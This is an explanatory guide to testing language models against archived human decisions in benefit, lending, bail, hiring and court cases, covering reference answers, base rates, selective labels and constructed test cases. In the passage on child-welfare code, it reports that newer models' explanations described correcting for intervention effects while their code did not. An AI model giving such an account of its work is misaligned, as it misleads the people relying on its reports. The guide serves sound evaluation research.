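# Testing a language model against past human decisions in high-stakes review

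## What a test against past decisions involves

A test against past decisions, or backtest, shows how a language model handles a type of case before an institution uses it on live ones. A language model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that is trained on very large amounts of text and answers written input with written output. The tester gives the model cases that people decided months or years earlier, with only the information those people had, and scores its answers against their decisions. Immigration departments, lenders, grant-makers, benefit offices and courts can all run such a test because they keep records of past cases. The test is inexpensive and doesn't affect anyone's claim. However, reviewers make mistakes, disagree with one another and sometimes treat one group worse than another (label bias), so a model that repeats their faults can score higher than one that avoids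 them.

In an invented case, a former warehouse worker, aged 52, claimed a disability benefit for a back injury in November 2024. Under the rules, she qualified if she could not stand for more than twenty minutes on most days and the condition would probably last a year. Her file held the claim form, a letter from her family doctor, a physiotherapist's report and an official's notes of an interview. The doctor wrote that she managed "short periods" on her feet and that the injury would last well over a year. The physiotherapist had measured her standing time at about fifteen minutes. A reviewer refused the claim because, in his view, the medical evidence did not establish the limit on her standing.

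Two years later, the office considers whether a language model could help with such claims and draws 200 old files from the archive, including hers. Her file now also contains the refusal letter, an appeal form and a hospital scan from the following spring. The tester removes these because the reviewer had none of them and the letter would reveal the result to the model, a fault known as leakage. This leaves the file as it stood on the morning of the decision, plus the rules then in force. *TEMPO* (2026), a method for backtesting language models, takes the same approach to legal disputes. In one of its examples, a challenge to how the US Social Security Administration interprets the word "disability", the model receives seven dated items of evidence.

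The tester asks for one word, approve or refuse, and then for reasons. The model answers "approve", citing the physiotherapist's fifteen minutes, and treats the doctor's phrase as consistent with that figure. The tester then scores the answer against another decision, called the reference answer. If the reference answer is the recorded decision, meaning the reviewer's original decision as archived, the model gets no mark for this case, because the reviewer refused the claim. But the claimant appealed, and in 2025 a tribunal awarded her the benefit on the original papers. If the tester uses the appeal result as the reference answer, the model gets full marks.

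### Three questions

Comparing the model's decision with the recorded one shows whether the model would have decided as the reviewer did. In the warehouse worker's case, it would not have. Judging whether the model would have decided correctly requires a better authority than the reviewer, and here the tribunal's ruling suggests that it would have. The archive cannot show whether the office would decide better if its reviewers used the model, because in 2024 no reviewer had the model's advice to follow or ignore.

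People often start with the first question and end up answering the second without noticing. The *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), a collection of texts on US health insurance, separates the two for appeals against an insurer's refusal to pay. One task is to predict whether law and contract call for overturning the refusal. Another is to predict what the outside reviewer will decide, which also depends on individual opinion, bias and perverse financial incentives. The same gap exists in child-welfare hotlines, one of the settings in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026). The record shows whether a hotline worker sent a report for investigation, but the worker had to judge the risk of harm to the child if nobody investigated.

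A model can even score lower on agreement with human judges because it applies the law more accurately. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided cases under nearly the same conditions as a group of human judges in earlier experiments. It followed the law more accurately than the judges did, and its formalism closely resembled that of a group of students, few of whom people would want as judges. This lowers its score on a test of agreement but raises it on a test of legal accuracy. Legal accuracy is the fair measure if judges depart from precedent by mistake, but this is much less clear if they depart from it because they see something that precedent doesn't account for. More test cases will not settle this old dispute about what judging is.

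The third question needs a different kind of study. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They point out that a tool may predict well without beating judges, and may beat judges without improving their decisions when it serves as advice. The first field trial with judges supports this. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes the design. The judge saw the tool's recommendation in randomly chosen cases, so the researchers could compare the judge alone, the judge with the tool, and the tool alone. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the trial covered 1,891 cases, that judges followed the tool about 70% of the time, and that the tool on its own made more errors than the human did.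 The tool was a simple points score, so the result is weak evidence of how a judge would fare with a language model, but it shows why a trial is needed to find out.

### The two-by-two table

A yes-or-no test produces four counts, whichever reference answer the tester picks. Suppose the reference answer is "approve" for 60 of the office's 200 claims and "refuse" for the other 140.

| | Reference answer: approve | Reference answer: refuse | Total |
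|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: approve** | 48 | 14 (false approvals) | 62 |
| **Model: refuse** | 12 (false refusals) | 126 | 138 |
| **Total** | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The model matches the reference answer in 48 + 126 = 174 cases, or 87%. In 14 cases it approves a claim that the reference answer refuses, a false approval. In 12 it refuses a claim that the reference answer approves, a false refusal. "False" here means only "different from the reference answer". The warehouse worker's claim counts as a false approval if the tester uses recorded decisions, and as a correct approval if the tester uses appeal results. (Statisticians write "false positive" and "false negative", which confuses people, because in bail research the "positive" is usually the defendant whom the tool expects to offend.)

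Whether 87% is good depends on the base rate, the share of cases that the reference answer approves. Here it is 60 in 200, or 30%, so a clerk who refused every claim without opening a file would match 140 of the 200 answers, or 70%. The model's achievement is its 17-point improvement on that result.

Suppose the same model reviews applications for a hardship grant for which only 5% of applicants qualify, and it still approves 80% of those who qualify and 10% of those who don't. Out of 200 applicants, it approves 8 of the 10 who qualify and 19 of the other 190. It matches the reference answer 179 times, or 89.5%, which is higher than before, but the clerk who refuses everyone now scores 95%. Of the model's 27 approvals, 19 are wrong, compared with 14 of 62 before. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a similar example from criminal justice, where a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more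 than 95% of the time if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend. Readers therefore need to know the base rate before they interpret a headline score.

The separate error counts also show a tendency to grant or refuse too often, which a single percentage can hide. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), physicians and psychologists granted disability certification benefits slightly more often than language models did. Across a national caseload, even a slight tendency towards refusal would affect many people.

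False refusals and false approvals rarely do equal harm, even when they are equally common. A false refusal in an asylum case can send someone back to danger. In lending, a false approval usually costs more, because a default can lose most of the loan while a false refusal loses only the interest. People also notice the two errors at different rates, because a wrongly refused claimant may appeal, while a wrongly approved one has no reason to.

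Suppose a second model also matches on 174 of the 200 claims, but makes 2 false refusals and 24 false approvals. If the office considers a false refusal four times as bad as a false approval, the first model's weighted error total is 12 × 4 + 14 = 62 and the second's is 2 × 4 + 24 = 32, so the second is better. If it considers a false approval four times as bad, the totals are 12 + 14 × 4 = 68 and 2 + 24 × 4 = 98, so the first is better. The office has to choose this weighting itself because it can't be derived from the data. Human judges make this choice too, mostly without stating it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi interpret part of the difference between strict and lenient judges as a preference for one error over the other. An office that runs a backtest has to write its preference down, preferably before it sees the scores.

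Many decisions also involve more than a yes or no. On the insurance claims in *InsClaimBench* (2026), six models were right about whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, but only 48% to 73% when the amount also had to be right. Averages over mixed caseloads can also mislead by hiding differences between types of case. One of the six models, Kimi-K2.6, was right about whether to pay in 87% of car claims and 70% of medical ones.

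### What is particular to language models

Older risk tools turn a short list of recorded facts, such as age, charge and previous convictions, into a score. A language model reads the whole file, so it can pick up details that a tool with nine numeric inputs would miss, such as a doctor's hesitant phrasing or a contradiction between the claim form and the interview. But the file contains only what somebody wrote down. If the reviewer saw the claimant wince as she sat down and the interviewer didn't note it, the model doesn't have that information. Whole files also make more work for the tester, who can check nine columns of numbers in a minute but may miss the one sentence on page 60 that reveals the past decision.

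The model also writes reasons, which an expert can check against the file, for example by looking up whether the physiotherapist's report really gives a figure of fifteen minutes. Good reasons do not prove that the model used them to reach its answer.

A language model may also give different results for the same inputs, which a points score does not. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, used real records of households seeking homelessness services in St Louis, and for confidentiality ran only models that they could keep on local machines. They had each model compare households in pairs and used the answers to rank the households by need. The rankings differed from run to run and from model to model. The rankings also predicted caseworkers' actual allocations less well than the questionnaire scores already in use, which were themselves poor predictors. Newer models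 may be more consistent, but a tester has to measure that for the specific model being tested.

A model's answers also depend on what else is in the input. Some offices will want to show the model similar past cases along with the rules. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models requests for approval together with three nearly identical past cases, and changed one part of those cases at a time. The decisions recorded on the past cases influenced the new answers, and an instruction not to rely on them weakened the effect without removing it. When the recorded decisions were removed, all six Claude and GPT models approved less often if the facts of the past cases called for approval than if they called for denial, by 13 to 41 percentage points. A backtest score therefore applies only to the combination of model, instructions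 and attachments that was tested.

Finally, the case may have been in the model's training data, since courts publish judgments and developers train models on published text. A model that has memorised the result can look as if it had worked it out.

### Where such tests come from

The method is about a century old. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Burgess of 3,000 people released on parole. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes it as the earliest comparison of its kind. Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each prisoner were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable share of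 cases undecided.

By 1954, when Meehl published a book on the subject, there were about 20 such comparisons, and in every one the formula had done at least as well as the expert. Grove and Meehl (1996) later counted 136. The formula did better in 64, the expert did better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, estimated that the formula was about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl excluded studies in which the expert and the formula judged different people, and comparisons in which the expert could pass on hard cases while the formula had to answer them all. Likewise, if the model in a backtest may answer "unsure", the tester cannot compare its score on the remaining cases with the reviewers' score on every case.

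This record is strong, but it mostly concerns events and conditions that somebody could later check, such as a parole violation, a bankruptcy or a diagnosis. Whether the warehouse worker was entitled to her benefit depends on how a rule applies to her case, which cannot be checked against a later event in the same way.

Studies of court prediction have used the decision itself as the target. Ruger et al. (2004), in *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, collected forecasts before oral argument for every case argued in the US Supreme Court's 2002 term. A statistical model predicted 75% of the results correctly, compared with 59.1% for legal experts. The model used general characteristics of each case, not the specific law or facts. A program can therefore predict a court's decisions fairly well without doing anything that resembles judging. This is a good reason not to treat a high agreement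 rate as evidence of legal skill.

Criminal-justice risk scores brought these methods into daily official use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who simulated past bail decisions and estimated that an algorithm could have cut either crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. A model that Kleinberg's team trained only to imitate the judges did better than the judges at reducing crime, presumably because it learned their general policy without some of their lapses. These results come from simulations. The field trial on cash bail found no gain, though it tested a cruder tool.

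*Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review that the Nuffield Foundation commissioned and published in July, mapped 45 AI tools in and around the UK justice system, mainly in civil and family justice. Of these, 27 were live, 12 were pilots and 6 were exploratory, and at least 28 used language models. Only seven tools had a public evaluation. One more evaluation was in progress, and Sargeant found none for the other 37 tools. Of the 27 live tools, 22 had no public evaluation. Government bodies ran three of the seven evaluations, academics ran three, and a vendor paid for one. The three run by government bodies were all of government-developed tools, two of them for Home Office asylum work.

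Sargeant labels each of the seven as a user survey, a mixed-methods study or an A/B trial, which compares work done with and without the tool. None of these labels suggests a backtest. This is only limited evidence of poor testing, because most of the 45 tools transcribe, summarise, search or give information rather than make decisions, and some institutions may have tested privately. UK researchers have run something like backtests, for instance on predicting the outcomes of employment tribunal cases, but Sargeant finds that the systems researchers study are increasingly not the ones that courts and agencies use. On whether decisions improve, the review found no UK study of what happened to any person whose case an AI-assisted process had triaged, advised on or decided.

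## Choosing what counts as the right answer

In the warehouse worker's case, the model's "approve" is wrong if judged against the reviewer's decision but right if judged against the tribunal's. The benefit office can't interpret a score until it chooses a reference answer, and it has five options. Its archive already holds the recorded decisions and, for some claims, an appeal result. It can also pay experts to decide old cases again, look at what happened to people afterwards, or write new cases whose right answers it knows in advance.

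### The recorded decision

Every closed file contains a recorded decision, so using those decisions as the reference answers takes almost no extra work and covers the whole caseload. Agreement with them measures how closely the model would reproduce the office's existing practice. An office sometimes needs to know this, for example when it wants to clear a backlog without changing who gets the benefit.

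The office should not treat agreement with the reviewers as correctness, because the reviewers may have made mistakes. Suppose they decided 20 of the 200 claims wrongly. A model that decides all 200 correctly agrees with them on 180, or 90%. A model that repeats their 20 mistakes and makes 20 more on other claims also agrees on 180, although it is right on only 160. A model that copied every reviewer decision would score 100%, higher than either, even though it would get 20 claims wrong.

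In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues criticize earlier hiring studies for scoring models by how well they matched human ratings, or by how often they picked people a firm had already hired. Recruiters make unsound and biased choices, so matching them is a poor sign that a model picks the better candidate.

A recorded decision may also depend on information outside the file. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a social worker who weighs what a caller said on the phone before recommending an investigation. If nobody wrote down what the caller said, a model that disagrees with her is marked wrong even though it never received that information.

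### The appeal result

An appeal result comes from a more senior body, which has usually heard argument against the first decision. To get it, the office only has to match its own files to the tribunal's. But appeals cover only some of the decisions. Suppose the reviewers refused 140 of the 200 claims, 30 of those claimants appealed and 12 won. The tribunal found 40% of the contested refusals wrong, but nobody knows how many of the other 110 were wrong. The reviewers could have wrongly refused anywhere from 12 of the 140 claims (9%), if all 110 were right, to 122 (87%), if all 110 were wrong. The truth is presumably much nearer the lower figure, but the appeals can't establish that, because whether people appeal depends on more than the strength of their case. Some have help from a lawyer or a determined relative, while others don't appeal because they never understood the refusal letter.

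Nobody appeals against getting a benefit, so a test made up of appeals leaves out the 60 approved claims. This hides mistaken approvals, but it also hides a serious fault in the model, which could refuse half of the people whom the office rightly approved without lowering its score. Collections of published judgments have a similar gap. *Judge AI*, a study that put a language model in the place of federal judges, avoided them partly for this reason, noting that the vast majority of cases settle or end without a published opinion.

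The tribunal may also have answered a different question from the reviewer's. If it saw the hospital scan from the following spring, its award doesn't show that the refusal was wrong given the papers available in November 2024. Some appeal bodies ask only whether the first decision was lawful or reasonable, so they can uphold a refusal even if they would have approved the claim themselves. A tester can deal with both problems by keeping only the appeals in which the tribunal decided the claim afresh on the original papers, though this leaves fewer cases.

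Higher courts also change their minds. The experiment in *Judge AI* uses the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief who had supported Bosnian Serb forces. In 2011 a trial chamber of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. The Appeals Chamber overturned the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes. In another case in 2014, it held that the offence required no such proof. A tester who took the 2013 acquittal as the right answer would penalise a model for applying the law as the chamber stated it a year later.

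### A fresh expert review

In a re-review, experts decide old cases again without seeing the recorded decision or the model's answer. Unlike appeals, it can cover any case, including approvals and refusals that nobody contested. It is also expensive. If two experts each spend 45 minutes on each of the 200 files, the office pays for 300 hours of senior staff time.

Paying experts gets the office a more careful opinion, but that opinion may still be wrong. Experts who trained in the same office share its habits. If reviewers there usually treat a phrase like "short periods" as too vague to count as evidence, the experts may do the same, and will then confirm the refusal of the warehouse worker's claim. Experts also disagree with one another, so the tester has to turn several opinions into one answer.

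Averaging human decisions is one way to choose the right answer, but it can mislead. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), 123 retired judges and three families of language models (GPT, Gemini and Claude) chose sentences in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Nobody knows the correct sentence in such cases, so the study used the judges' average. All the models came closer to that average than the judges did. The study concludes that models which pass this test are closer to any plausible correct sentence.

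A model can be closer to the judges' average sentence than most judges are without being more accurate. Suppose five judges choose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, and a model chooses 9 every time. The judges' average is 8, so the model misses it by 1 year, while the judges miss it by 2.4 years on average. If the right sentence is 4 years, however, the model misses by 5 years and the judges by an average of 4. Individual judges' sentences vary around their average, so any consistent decision-maker whose answer is near that average will look good on this measure. The finding that the models were more consistent than the judges is sound and useful, but whether they were more accurate depends on whether the average was right.

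### The later outcome

A later outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the file. A lender can see whether a borrower repaid, and a court can see whether a defendant came back for trial. Institutions that already track such events can use them with little extra work. Others have to wait, and a test on five-year loans takes five years. For many legal decisions, no later event would show whether the decision was right. If the warehouse worker's back had healed by the summer of 2025, that would not show how long she could stand in November 2024. It also would not show that a long illness had been improbable then, since unlikely recoveries happen.

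Even when there is an event to measure, it is usually a substitute for what the institution cares about. Guerdan and colleagues list common substitutes: the cost of medical care for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, and a supervisor's review for job performance. A substitute can fit one group worse than another. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a measure of need. It appeared to predict spending equally well for Black and White patients, so testing it against later spending would not have revealed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

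The decision can also change the outcome. A child-welfare hotline needs to know what would happen to a child if nobody investigated, but its records include many children who did better because investigators visited and helped them. A model trained on the raw records will therefore rate similar children as low-risk, and may recommend against giving them the same help. The usual remedy is to use only the records of children who received no intervention. This works if, after accounting for recorded differences, these children resemble the others in every way that affects the outcome, and if some children of every type received no intervention.

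Offices may well ask a language model to write the code for this kind of analysis. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* reports a test in which researchers asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write a program that predicts what the risk would be without intervention. Each request described the problem and the data and included ten sample rows. Without further guidance, none of the six models tested in August 2026 produced code that solved the problem for child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models, added in September, solved it in 23% of child-welfare answers, 2% of healthcare answers and 78% of answers in an employment setting.

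In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare answers, the explanation included the point that past decisions affect outcomes, but the code did not correct for this. Someone who read only the explanation could have thought the problem was solved. The newer models almost always got it right once the request described the intervention and how the office would use the predictions. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the success rate across the study was 99% to 100%. An office should therefore decide for itself which outcome it wants, put that in the request and have someone check the code. The same paper cites an experiment in which 92% of expert analysts adopted the outcome measure that their AI assistant had been randomly instructed to favour.

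### Outcomes that exist only for approved cases

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, where a "label" is a recorded outcome. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain how this affects predictions in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. A lender that wants to know how often applicants of a certain kind default has records that show the rate only for those a loan officer judged safe.

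Suppose a lender received 1,000 applications. Its staff approved 600, and 60 of those borrowers defaulted, a failure rate of 10%. The lender then runs a language model on all 1,000 applications, and the model also approves 600, but not quite the same ones.

| | Applications | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff and model both approve** | 500 | 35 |
| **Staff approve, model refuses** | 100 | 25 |
| **Staff refuse, model approves** | 100 | unknown |
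| **Staff and model both refuse** | 300 | unknown |

The model would have approved 600 loans, but the lender knows the outcomes of only the 500 that the staff also approved. Of those, 35 failed, a rate of 7%. This rate leaves out the 100 loans that the staff refused, which may well be the model's worst. The model's failure rate across all 600 loans would be 5.8% (35 failures) if all 100 of those borrowers had repaid, and 22.5% (135 failures) if all 100 had defaulted. Without further assumptions, the lender can say only that the rate lies between these two figures, called bounds. The staff's failure rate of 10% also lies between them, so the test has not shown whether the model or the staff is better.

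Later outcomes are less informative about models whose decisions differ more from the staff's, because more of those models' approvals have no outcome and the range of possible failure rates is wider. Here one in six of the model's approvals has no outcome, so the range is 16.7 percentage points wide. A model that copied the staff exactly would have no missing outcomes and a precise failure rate of 10%.

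The table does simplify the lender's question. The model in effect swaps one group of 100 borrowers for another. In the group it drops, 25 borrowers failed, so the model chooses better than the staff if fewer than 25 in the group it adds would have failed.

The failure rate also leaves out people who would have repaid but never got a loan. To count them, the tester can call a decision right if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. By that measure the staff made between 540 and 940 right decisions, depending on the 400 unknown outcomes, and the model made between 490 and 890. The two can still be compared despite these wide ranges, because both refused 300 of those 400 applications, and the outcomes of those 300 would change both scores equally. The result again depends on the 100 applicants whom only the model would approve, and staff and model again break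 even if 25 of them would default.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

The most common assumption, which statisticians call "missing at random", is that refused applicants would have done as well as approved applicants whose files look the same. Suppose that approved borrowers who resemble the missing 100 defaulted 12% of the time. The tester adds 12 failures to the known 35 and gets 47 out of 600, or 7.8%, which is better than the staff's 10%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that under this assumption, and with enough approved cases of every kind, a tester can replace a range with a single estimate.

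The assumption fails when staff act on something that isn't in the file. If a loan officer refused an applicant for contradicting himself at the interview, and nobody recorded the contradiction, the applicant looks safer on paper than he was. Using letters and interview notes, the tester can match applicants on more details than a short list of recorded facts allows, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

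A more cautious tester can assume the staff had some skill, so the people they refused were at least as risky as similar people they approved. The 7.8% rate is then a lower bound. To get an upper bound, the tester has to decide how much riskier the refused applicants could have been. At twice the risk, 24 of the 100 would default and the model's rate would be 59 out of 600, or 9.8%. The model would still be slightly better than the staff, but its advantage would disappear at 2.1 times the risk. This result is more useful than a single figure because experienced loan officers can argue about whether a factor of two is realistic.

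Comparing refused cases with similar approved ones also requires that some similar cases were approved. The standard correction gives more weight to approved cases of a kind that staff usually refuse. If staff approve one in four applicants of some type, each approved one counts as four. If they never approve that type, the correction has no cases to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this happens often, because the cases people find easiest to refuse never get an outcome. They point out that in New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model's predictions about such people are guesses based on the records of very different defendants.

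Their remedy is to trust people where they are consistent. They estimate how likely staff are to approve each case. If the chance is below a small threshold, 5% in their experiments, they treat a refusal as a bad outcome. Suppose 20 of the lender's missing 100 are applications that almost any loan officer would refuse. The tester counts all 20 as failures and applies the 12% rate to the other 80, which gives 35 + 20 + 9.6 = 64.6 failures, or 10.8%. The model now looks worse than the staff, although only the assumption about those 20 applications has changed.

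De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this method on 83,311 referrals to the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The outcome, whether a child later went into care, was recorded only for cases that call workers had sent for investigation. The method made little difference to measured performance on the real data, probably because workers were rarely near-unanimous in closing a case. The team then altered the data to simulate workers who confidently and correctly closed many cases. A model trained only on recorded outcomes did badly on those cases, and a test that used only recorded outcomes did not detect the problem. The method's weakness is that staff can be consistently wrong, and the team acknowledges that consistency can come from shared misconceptions or biases. If loan officers have always refused applicants from one district out of prejudice, the method records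 all of those applicants as defaults.

### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed another solution in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It relies on some reviewers approving more people than others. They called it contraction because it starts with the set of people a lenient reviewer approved and shrinks it.

Suppose the lender's 1,000 applications went by lot to two loan officers, 500 each. The lenient officer approved 350, of which 40 failed. The strict one approved 250, of which 20 failed, a rate of 8%. The tester takes the lenient officer's 350 approvals, all of which have outcomes, and has the model refuse the 100 that it considers riskiest. This leaves 250, the same number that the strict officer approved from a similar pile. If 14 of those 250 failed, the model's rate is 5.6%. No outcome is missing, and the comparison holds even if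 the officers noticed things that the file omits. (Fourteen failures against 20 could easily be luck, so a real test needs far more cases.)

The bail study by Kleinberg's team used both approaches. To calculate its headline figures for crime and jailing, the team needed outcomes for defendants whom judges had jailed, so it filled these in from released defendants with similar records. It then checked the result by comparing lenient and strict judges in New York City, who handled broadly similar defendants. When the algorithm selected additional people to jail from those the lenient judges had released, it made better choices than the stricter judges had. The stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. This check makes the headline figures more believable, but it does not confirm their size.

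Contraction depends on the lottery that assigns cases to reviewers. If the office sends difficult claims to its most experienced reviewers, a reviewer who seems strict may just have had weaker applications. The model also has to rank cases by risk, so the tester must ask it for a probability or a score as well as a one-word answer. The biggest gap is that contraction only tests further refusals. The lenient officer refused 150 people, and the method can't show whether the model would have been right to approve any of them. This may not matter much to a lender worried about defaults, but a benefit office whose main worry is wrongful refusals would learn little about them.

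Bounds can sometimes settle a question even when the individual scores stay uncertain, as they could in the lender's case if only 20 outcomes were missing instead of 100. Liu and colleagues extend this idea to accuracy and fairness together. They ask whether a rule already in use could be among the best available, meaning that any rule more accurate for one group would be less accurate for another or less fair. They measure fairness here by how close the groups' approval rates are. If no possible set of missing outcomes would make the current rule one of the best, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

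This has legal uses because US employment law can forbid a selection method with unequal effects, even a job-related one, if another method would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. The work is mathematical so far, and the software and applications to real data are still in development. It covers only certain measures of accuracy and fairness unless the tester assumes that outcomes are missing at random.

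### A constructed case with a known answer

A tester who writes the cases can avoid the problems of missing outcomes and mistaken reviewers. The benefit office could make two versions of an anonymised claim, one in which the physiotherapist measured a standing time of fifteen minutes and one in which it was thirty-five. It would change the other evidence only where needed to match. Under the twenty-minute rule, only the claimant in the first version qualifies. The first time the office uses these new versions, they also can't have been in the model's training data.

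Castleman and colleagues did this for hiring. They collected 186 job advertisements in 25 categories and had language models list each job's required and preferred qualifications, then write a basic résumé that met exactly the requirements. Removing some required qualifications produced a weaker candidate, and adding some preferred ones produced a stronger candidate. The better candidate in each pair has every relevant qualification the other has, plus others, so no reasonable recruiter could prefer the other candidate on merit. The team measured how often each of nine models chose the better candidate. A model that picked at random would be right half the time.

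Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 96% of pairs. Larger and newer models generally did better than smaller and older ones, but many scored below 95%. The models did worst when the two résumés were similar. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful because anyone can generate new pairs and repeat the test.

The team also made pairs of candidates with the same qualifications, worded differently, and different signals of race and gender. The right answer for these pairs is to decline to choose. The models did not reliably decline, and in some occupations, such as software engineering, some favoured Black candidates and women. A test against past hires could not have measured this, because a firm that fills one post from two equal candidates has no record that they were equal.

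The work is in checking that the constructed answer is right. The researchers read 54 of the unequal pairs and 26 of the reworded ones, removed four with minor errors, and dropped pairs whose difference was trivial. These corrections changed no model's score by more than 0.03. The researchers also used two models to write the résumés, because a model may favour text it wrote itself.

Constructed cases are misleading because they are simpler than real ones. Recruiters seldom compare a candidate with someone who has all the same qualifications plus two more. They compare someone who has ten years' experience and no certificate with someone who has three years' experience and a certificate, and the method has no known answer for that comparison. Castleman and colleagues therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for real-world use. A low score is more informative, because a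 model that fails to identify thirty-five minutes as longer than twenty should not be deciding benefit claims.

### How the choice decides who made the error

Two experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran show how much a test's result depends on the reference answer. Both gave language models constructed cases that US federal judges had already decided, and the experimental design determined the legally correct answer.

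The first is the war-crimes appeal in *Judge AI*. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports the original experiment, which replaced Perišić with one of two fictional defendants. One regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, while the other showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Half of the judges received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and half received one that favoured reversing it. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the defendant's character did. They upheld the two men's convictions at rates that differed by 45 percent, although the exact size of that effect is uncertain because there were only 31 judges.

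GPT-4o did the reverse, following the precedent and ignoring the defendant's character. The working-paper version of *Judge AI* reports that prompts urging GPT-4o to act more like a human judge did not succeed. In two of the four versions of the case, the precedent and sympathy favored opposite outcomes. A tester who scores those versions by the precedent will mark GPT-4o right and the judges who followed their sympathies wrong, but a test against recorded decisions would use what most of the judges did as the right answer and reverse those marks.

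The second experiment used a more ordinary case. A passenger was severely injured in an accident while her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. The judge only had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which capped such damages at $250,000, or that of Nebraska, which had no cap. In half the versions, the court was in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, it was in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters designed the materials so that the state with the most significant relationship was the one where both people lived. The accident always happened in the other state, so the two rules always gave opposite answers.

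Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide this case. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no effect of sympathy. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, then gave the case to GPT-5, which applied the legally correct law every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones that don't reason at length before they answer, and the gap was small.

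A perfectly consistent judge could score close to 52%, about the same as tossing a coin. Someone who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case, for a score of about 50%. There is some evidence that judges did this. In their own summary, which Lutzi (2023) published on a conflict-of-laws blog, Spamann and Klerman say that judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to use the place-of-accident rule. But they also found the Wyoming decisions less predictable than they had expected, so this habit can't be the whole explanation.

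Posner and Saran keep the original definition of an error, a departure from the law, but they doubt that it is always fair to the judges. A standard such as South Dakota's deliberately leaves room for discretion. A judge may weigh a case's connections with both states and reasonably decide that the parties' home state matters less than the experimenters thought. Posner and Saran also raise a broader possibility, drawn from the school of thought known as legal realism, that judges sometimes depart even from a clear rule because following it would be unjust, and that this may help the law to develop and the public to accept it. If so, a model that never departs from the rules could endanger the rule of law. An early version of *Judge AI* argued that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength" (quoted in Norton, 2025).

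The argument fits the war-crimes case better than the car accident. A judge who is less willing to uphold a repentant man's conviction is at least responding to something many people consider morally important, even if it has no bearing on his guilt. In the accident case, the judges did not favour the more sympathetic person. Applying an older rule in a state that has replaced it looks more like habit than a search for justice. Spamann and Klerman found some bias towards plaintiffs, though, which might reflect a belief that injured people should receive full compensation. Discretion under a standard can't explain the errors in Wyoming, because Wyoming's rule leaves judges no discretion.

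The benefit office's rules contain both kinds of question. Whether someone can stand for more than twenty minutes is close to Wyoming's rule, and a reviewer who decides against clear evidence has made a mistake. The office can test the model on such questions with constructed cases. Whether a condition will "probably" last a year calls for judgment, and two careful reviewers may differ without either being wrong. A fresh expert review is the better reference answer for these questions, and the office should expect the experts to disagree on some claims.

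## Preparing past cases without revealing the outcome

Once the benefit office has chosen its reference answers, it takes six steps to prepare old claims for testing the model. It sets the period and the types of claim, draws a sample, restores each file to its state on the day of the decision, and removes any later information. It then sets some claims aside for the final test and finalizes the instructions and the model version. Most mistakes in this work raise the model's score, so they are easy to overlook.

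### Choosing the period and the claims

The cases should all date from after the last change in the rules. If the standing limit was ten minutes until April 2024, a reviewer before then could correctly refuse someone able to stand for fifteen, but the same decision would be wrong under the current rules.

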